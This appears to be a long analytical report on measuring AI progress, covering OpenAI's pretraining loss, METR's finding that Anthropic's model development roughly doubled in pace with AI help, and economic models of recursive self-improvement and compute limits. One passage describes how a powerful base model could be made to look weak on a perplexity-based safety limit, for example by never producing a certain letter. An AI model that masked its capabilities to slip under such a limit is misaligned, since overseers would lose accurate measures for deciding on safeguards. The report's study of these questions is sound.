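Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. A small test set makes each score less precise, but all the models are tested on the same text, so the effect of an unusually easy or difficult passage partly cancels out in comparisons between them.

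A more specific problem is that OpenAI changed tokenizers, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. If o200k split OpenAI's code into, for illustration, 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model that predicted the code equally well would have a log-perplexity about 5% higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 under o200k, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement.

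If OpenAI didn't correct for this change, progress from 2023 to 2024 was better than it looks and the true acceleration is smaller than sevenfold. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a drop in 2026. Only another change, to shorter tokens, could have artificially lowered the newest scores.

Because of the same uncertainty, the published losses can't show whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. The floor is below 0.73, so GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.18. Under the 2022 law, the roughly tenfold increase in compute that Karpathy described should have removed about 30% of this loss, or at least 0.054. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than two-thirds of the predicted improvement, which suggests that the run went wrong. But with the illustrative 5% correction, the improvement becomes 0.082 and the shortfall disappears.

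Code is also a narrow test. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it improves less on history or medicine. If OpenAI's earlier models wrote some of the code in the test, newer models trained on similar machine-written code might also predict it better. Publishing losses on several kinds of text would show how much either effect matters.

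### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft has published the only figure from another company that outsiders can compare directly with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. Microsoft tested the model on OpenAI's dataset with OpenAI's permission and used the same tokenizer. Suleyman said the result was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

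This makes it less likely that the low 2026 losses come from something peculiar to OpenAI's models. It also shows that a second developer could get far below GPT-4's loss with the methods and compute of 2026. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and has access to the test data. One figure also isn't enough to tell whether Microsoft's progress sped up too.

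Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers could report bits per byte instead:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Bits per byte measures how much information a model needs to reproduce a given amount of text, however the tokenizer divides it. If tokens in OpenAI's code averaged four bytes, MAI-2 Base would need about 0.30 bits per byte. Companies would still have to agree on a shared test set to compare their models.

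The Anthropic losses that Kaplan published on December 4 also fell, by about 10% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's improvement is unique, but the comparison is imperfect because Fable is a different class of model from Sonnet.

### Stalled, then moving again

The doubters of 2024 were right about OpenAI in one important respect, since its released base models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly improved on this test for almost three years. The reports about Orion were early signs of a real problem that lasted until about the end of 2025.

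They were wrong if they thought the problem was a fundamental limit. Loss on the same test then fell further in a year than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raschka also goes too far when he says the data support his view that pretraining is not plateauing. OpenAI's pretraining did plateau, at least by this measure, and then began improving again.

The drop gives people who believe in steady progress good evidence that research can build up unseen. But their argument applies better to the field as a whole, where other developers kept publishing improvements, than to any one company. A method that works in small experiments has little effect on the frontier while a company can't get its largest training runs to work.

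OpenAI's users saw no comparable stall. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found came in the middle of the flat stretch, which is possible because loss doesn't measure gains from RL. The sevenfold change in 2026 is therefore not a sevenfold change in how quickly finished models improve. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

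The measure may also become less reliable now that Pachocki has proposed it as a limit. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. A company could use a subtler version of this trick to make a powerful base model look weak. OpenAI had no such reason to distort the numbers it collected for its own use between 2022 and 2026, so this concern applies mainly to future data.

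### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, because he believes AI could transform deep learning research as suddenly as it began producing results in mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open math problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another.

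He admits that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but researchers have to test a pretraining idea in large runs. An AI that produced a hundred good ideas a day would still have to wait for the results. But researchers may have missed ideas simple enough that small experiments would show their value.

The link between loss and these breakthroughs is also uncertain. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi points out that loss, post-training and everything else were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. One jump is also limited evidence for when another will happen in a different field.

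Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If released models kept improving at METR's rate of 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2's 0.76, they would reach 0.70 around April 2027 and 0.68 in late May. At the pre-2026 rate, they would not reach 0.70 until 2029. Reaching that range by mid-2027 would show only that the recent pace had continued. An avalanche should make losses fall clearly faster, unless the models are already near the floor.

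Pachocki also doubts that alignment and monitoring will improve fast enough for companies to use the full potential acceleration. If companies adopt the limit he proposes, loss could level off in 2027 while pretraining research speeds up.

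## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

Pachocki thinks AI could transform pretraining research as soon as 2027. Others believe a milder version of this began in late 2025, once the leading companies' models could do a useful share of the work of building the next ones. The best evidence is a 2026 internal investigation at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason.

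### Public scores in late 2026

In late 2026, the best ECI score moved above its trend of about 14 points a year. The record was 162.5 in June. In November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. The record rose 11.5 points in those five months, compared with 6 at the usual pace. The two scores have a combined margin of error of about 4 points, so noise probably can't explain all of the above-trend rise. The increase was less steep over a longer period. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year, about 1.4 times the trend.

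OpenAI's measurements show a smaller change. On its internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure, and the two indexes may be scaled slightly differently.

Time horizons are growing very fast but don't show a recent acceleration. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. But METR had already estimated in January that the doubling time was about three months, and its tasks have changed too much since then for the small difference between the two estimates to be meaningful.

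Still, steady exponential growth is mildly surprising to people who expected the gains from RL to fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of companies' compute. By November there was no clear sign of a slowdown.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that companies use internally, so METR asked to see them. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its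 models.

The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, records of training compute, and data on how efficient pretraining and RL had become, but they did not try the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Dating models this way puts released and unreleased ones on the same timeline, so a longer wait before release can't make progress look slower.

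METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the AECI converts test results into points, which requires an assumption about how many easy and hard tasks each benchmark contains. If the index spaces the highest scores further apart, the same test results look like faster recent progress. With different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

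METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team did not fully agree on this judgment, which draws partly on internal evidence that isn't public.

| Data | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
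| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, as reported with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Public ECI record, GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, against Epoch AI's trend | About 1.4 |
| OpenAI's internal ECI since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend | About 1.2 |

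The rows use different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable, but Anthropic's own models consistently show a larger change than the industry as a whole. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration wasn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including their scores hides a real acceleration.

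Even a modest speed-up would have surprised many specialists. METR explains that a company should find it hard to speed up its progress without a remarkable increase in some other input, because returns diminish and progress depends on larger training runs. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Why METR credits AI

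METR first ruled out bigger training runs as the cause of the acceleration, because it was confident that Anthropic's training compute was not growing any faster than before. It also considered causes such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

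Suppose that Anthropic used to gain 15 AECI points a year and now gains 30. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be responsible for 12 of the extra 15 points, and without it the company would still be gaining 18 a year. If the true acceleration were only 1.3 times rather than 2, the same 80% would be 3.6 points a year. So uncertainty about the size of the acceleration matters at least as much as uncertainty about the 80%.

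The argument about duration works well against a one-time cause such as a large new dataset, which should produce a jump and then a return to the old pace. It works less well against hiring, because new researchers keep contributing after their first year. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR saw the company's headcount and could judge whether it had grown enough to explain the speed-up, but readers of the public report can't.

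The timing also only partly supports AI as an explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic tracks how much of its research AI does, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The acceleration began in October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work, so it could have contributed only as an assistant.

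METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its account is therefore right only if those causes faded while AI's contribution grew, or if the pace increased further during 2026. Either is possible, and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen recently, which it lists among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

It also gives reasons the estimate could be too high. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, and scores near the top are less informative.

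#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

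Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a higher and a lower figure. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy calls for stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and its public risk report in August placed the acceleration below that level. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and said it was plausible that the acceleration had exceeded a factor of 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

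METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings make it less likely that METR simply accepted the company's account. However, METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access.

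### One jump or a lasting change?

When there are only a few models to compare, a single jump in capability can look like a change in pace. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, by the company's own calculations. That line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it. If research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. The gap suggests that something specific to Mythos Preview caused the jump.

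With so few models, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the break is placed. When Anthropic placed it at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier pace. Placing it at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave a new pace of 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The second figure mostly reflects the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it shouldn't be treated as a trend.

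Later models can distinguish a jump from a lasting change. If progress continues at its old pace $s$ after a single jump of $J$ points, the average pace over the $t$ years since the supposed break, divided by the old pace, is

$$1 + \frac{J}{s\,t}$$

With a jump of 5.8 points and an old pace of 13.6 points a year, this ratio is 1.85 after half a year, 1.43 after one year and 1.21 after two. A single jump therefore looks at first as if the pace has nearly doubled, but the apparent speedup shrinks as new models arrive.

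Anthropic's ratio moved in the opposite direction. Infobae reports that the company's technical document for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. A single jump would have to be about 12 points, twice the size of the jump Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview, to produce an average of 1.9 after a full year.

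The released models' scores don't settle whether progress is accelerating gradually. Kaplan's figures give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points in June 2024 and Fable 5 169.9 two years later. A steady gain of 15 points a year would have brought Fable 5 to 160. A single jump of 10 points would explain the difference as well as gradual acceleration would. The case against a single jump therefore depends mainly on three unreleased models that outsiders can't test. All three finished training within a few months of one another, and if they share one new base model or training method, they may amount to a second jump.

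### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist has proposed another explanation after looking at each company's scores separately. Each company's trend became steeper only once, OpenAI's with its first reasoning models in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. The gain from RL could explain both changes if Anthropic got it later, and AI-driven research would then not be needed to explain either.

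Kaplan's figures allow a rough check:

| Models compared | Period | AECI points gained | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.1 | February 2025 to August 2026 | 34.1 | 23 |
| o3 to Fable 5.1 | April 2025 to August 2026 | 25.6 | 19 |

Anthropic's later pace is almost the same as the pace OpenAI reached in 2024 and early 2025. In April 2025, Anthropic's best model in these figures was 8.5 points behind o3, so it had catching up to do. Taken together, the two companies' models show no acceleration from o3 to Fable 5.1. This comparison favors nostalgebraist because it starts from o3, which came just after OpenAI's jump, and it leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. But it is consistent with METR's finding of a smaller speed-up across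 all developers.

OpenAI's recent pace also supports this explanation. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at public prices. If such use had doubled the pace of progress, the growth in OpenAI's scores should have sped up a second time, but its internal index shows a gain of only 16.4 points a year. AI may have helped OpenAI less than it helped Anthropic, or OpenAI may have needed AI's help to avoid slowing down as its early gains from RL ran out. The index can't distinguish between these possibilities.

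METR's finding about compute addresses only part of the objection, because RL's share of training compute could have grown while the total rose at a steady rate. METR had compute figures for individual parts of training, so it could have checked whether this happened, but the public report doesn't include those figures.

Some evidence also suggests that a late gain from RL isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the break in October 2025, so most of the gain would have had to come from a later, larger increase in RL. And RL can't explain the improvement in Anthropic's pretraining loss between that model and Fable 5.

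### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees voted with emoji reactions and spent little time on their answers. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to a small sample, coarse answer options and the wording of the questions, and finding that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". When an earlier poll suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked the company what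 the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people felt faster than they were.

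Even if every employee really were 12 times as fast, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. Some parts of the work don't speed up when the researcher does, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes a share $p$ of the time between one model and the next go $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If that share is 55%, a value chosen to match METR's estimate, a twelvefold gain in that part of the work would make overall progress 2.0 times as fast. The earlier sixfold gain would already have made it 1.85 times as fast, so doubling everyone's productivity since then would have added very little. Even infinitely fast employees would make overall progress only 2.2 times as fast.

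Research is more flexible than this formula, since researchers can use the time they save to try more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because they took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. But the skipped experiments were probably the less promising ones, so running ten times as many doesn't produce ten times as many useful results. Experiments also need chips, which AI doesn't supply.

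#### Evidence from code and trade-offs

The amount of code engineers write is easier to measure than their productivity. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, the total output of Anthropic's researchers would have more than doubled under several standard economic models.

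A simple calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose coding contributes a third of the value of research, so a 1% increase in code raises output by a third of a percent. Eight times as much code then doubles output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than human code that does the same job. Kwa's result also concerns researchers' output, which is only one of the inputs to better models.

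OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. These answers imply a limit on how much staff think the agents help. If losing 30% of its compute would cut a team's output by at most 30%, a team that would give up no more than that must think the agents multiply its output by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The same reasoning for people gives at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

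Both limits are below METR's estimate for Anthropic and far below 12. They come from hypothetical questions asked at a different company, and a team that lost 40% of its people overnight might lose more than 40% of its output. Still, researchers seem to value AI agents much less when they compare them with chips and colleagues than when they estimate their own speed.

AI has also done less so far to speed up choosing what to try. The specialists OpenAI consulted said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Pretraining researchers had developed some of their ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, as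 reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The explanations fit the past about equally well, but they imply different scores in 2027. The table assumes that Anthropic's old pace was 15 AECI points a year and that its current pace is 1.9 times as fast, or about 28:

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace in 2027 | OpenAI and Google |
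|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of the research and speeds it up further | Above 28 and rising | Speed up as their models take on more of the work |
| AI has given research a lasting boost of fixed size | About 28 | One lasting rise each, once they use AI as effectively |
| RL gains arrived late at Anthropic | Falls from 28 towards 15 as RL stops growing faster than the budget | No second rise |
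| A single jump with the Mythos models | About 15 | Little change |

The gap between a pace of 28 and a pace of 15 would exceed the combined margin of error within about four months. Distinguishing a fixed boost from a growing one would take longer, and outsiders would need scores for unreleased models to make either comparison reliably. A deliberate slowdown, which Amodei called for in September 2026, would invalidate the test because Anthropic's pace would fall whichever explanation was right.

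Anthropic's automation figures could provide a separate check. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from them that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If Claude's share of the work rises that quickly while the AECI keeps gaining about 28 points a year, the tasks AI has taken over are probably not the ones that limit progress.

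## Whether gains can continue if compute and data grow more slowly

The supply of chips, money, electricity and text may limit progress more than research tasks do, and the supply of each may soon grow more slowly. Better algorithms could make up for that, but only if researchers can keep finding them without needing more and more chips and staff.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that works out to about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute. They assume that better algorithms help in the same way, by raising effective compute. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, and that spending then stops growing, so that compute rises only as fast as chips get cheaper:

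| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth rates | 5x | 3x | 18 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms unaffected | 1.5x | 3x | 10 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow equally | 1.5x | 1.5x | 5 |

The first row is above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI observes, so these numbers are only approximate, but the last two rows differ widely. A halt in spending growth would cut the yearly gain by about 70% if algorithmic progress depends on growing budgets, and by 45% if it doesn't.

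### How fast the inputs are growing

METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months, so limits on inputs matter mostly for 2028 and later. The first two growth rates below already conflict. The chip stock and revenue figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the rest come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5x since 2020 |
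| Computing power of all AI chips in existence | about 3.3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5x |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5x since 2023 |

Training compute can't outgrow the stock of chips forever. Longer training runs have covered most of the difference so far. The stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year and runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which together allow training compute to grow about 4.6-fold a year. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Emberson and Edelman, who expected in 2025 that runs would stop getting longer by around 2027. After that, fivefold annual growth would require developers to put a rising share of the world's chips into single runs.

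The stock of chips should also grow more slowly, because if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Unless chip sales speed up again, growth in training compute will probably fall to roughly 2.5x to 3.3x a year.

Data center plans also suggest that compute will grow more slowly. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the capacity of the largest site would grow by only about 2.2x a year. This isn't a strict limit, because developers can train one model across several sites. Sites of this size use about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. They take about two years to build, so companies must already have started most of the large sites they will use in 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that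 local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Epoch AI still thinks the main trends will continue through 2030, but money may run short sooner. A training system of about 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. Its 2026 successor, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, costs perhaps $22 billion to $35 billion. That is about six times the cost for 14 times the compute. Two more steps of this size would bring the cost to about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. A company might just manage to pay for the first, but the second would probably require AI revenue of around a trillion dollars a year.

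On this projection, growth in pretraining compute has to slow between 2027 and 2030. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only through cheaper chips, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months.

Revenue could postpone that date, since better models earn more money to spend on chips. But training costs have been growing faster than revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, fund most of AI companies' spending. Compute growth therefore depends heavily on what investors expect.

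### The stock of human text

Larger models also need more text. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion. Llama 3 and Kimi K2 were each trained on about 15 trillion.

The 2022 scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would reduce the gains from compute. With unlimited text, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP would halve the reducible loss. With only 15 trillion tokens, each used once, the same increase would remove 22% of it, and no amount of compute could remove more than 28%.

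According to Chan and colleagues' summary of a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Results from 2026 show no sign of a shortage yet, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year than in the three years before, but they can't confirm or refute a forecast about 2028.

Developers can also make data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how this works in mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model writes many problems and solutions, a program discards the ones that fail, and the rest become training text for the next model. Reinforcement learning environments supply experience in a similar way. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself for four hours.

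These methods work best where a computer can score the result quickly. AI research is partly like this, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Biology is harder, because the test may be a slow, expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of human text might therefore slow progress in some subjects and hardly affect others.

Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that developers can keep producing more post-training data and that AI could help design RL environments.

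### Returns to research

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. It comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The proportional growth rate of software efficiency, $A$, can be modeled as $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If $\beta$ is above zero and effort stays constant, growth slows as $A$ rises.

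In other fields, keeping up the same rate of progress has usually taken far more research effort over time. Bloom and colleagues found this in areas such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if the number of contributors and their ability to share results grow fast enough.

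The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ measures the returns to research. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill, doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by $2^r$ in the long run. If $r = 1$, research effort that triples every year leads to efficiency that triples every year.

Under this equation, algorithmic progress depends on growing inputs. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and growth in research effort drops suddenly from 3x to 1.5x a year. Algorithmic progress would slow from 3x a year to about 2x after one year and 1.65x after three. A slowdown in spending would therefore take a few years to have its full effect on algorithms.

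AI could replace the missing effort. If AI did all the research and every doubling of software efficiency doubled the effective number of AI researchers, $E$ would grow in proportion to $A$. Progress would then slow down, hold steady or speed up depending on whether $r$ is below, at or above 1. The table assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use:

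| Returns $r$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 5.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 42 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 months |

The last row soon runs into a practical problem, because by the third doubling, efficiency doubles in less time than a frontier training run takes, often three months or more. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't run away to infinity unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Developers can shorten the loop by post-training an existing model, but nobody knows by how much.

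### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. Using the averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make software progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. They do not account for limits on compute and data.

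The true value of $r$ may well be lower. The estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs, or have been possible only with them. The estimates also measure research effort by the number of people who publish papers, which could bias the result in either direction. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and one brilliant AI researcher might find ideas that any number of mediocre ones would miss.

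Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, which includes both staff and chips. They assume efficiency has grown roughly threefold a year, as staff and chips each have, so their estimate is 1. Chan and colleagues' $r$ is the return to labor alone, so it should be lower than a return that includes chips. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, $r$ is probably below 1, in which case a software-only loop would fade.

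They then find that one extra ECI point must add 15% to research effort for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs. To estimate the actual figure, they start from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gain comes to 9% a point. By their estimate, the loop is therefore not yet strong enough, even using a fourfold figure that they think is too high.

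This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

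Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this made total effort grow much faster but algorithms did not improve any faster, the return to research has fallen.

### Whether experiments need ever more compute

An AI researcher with a good idea still needs chips to test it. If experiments must grow as frontier models grow, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve less and less.

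In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that time, so they could estimate the elasticity of substitution from how strongly the companies shifted towards compute. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back progress.

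Their first model uses raw compute and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which implies that labor can easily replace compute. Their second model instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and its estimate is about zero. In that case, adding researchers without running more of these experiments would produce no extra progress. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion.

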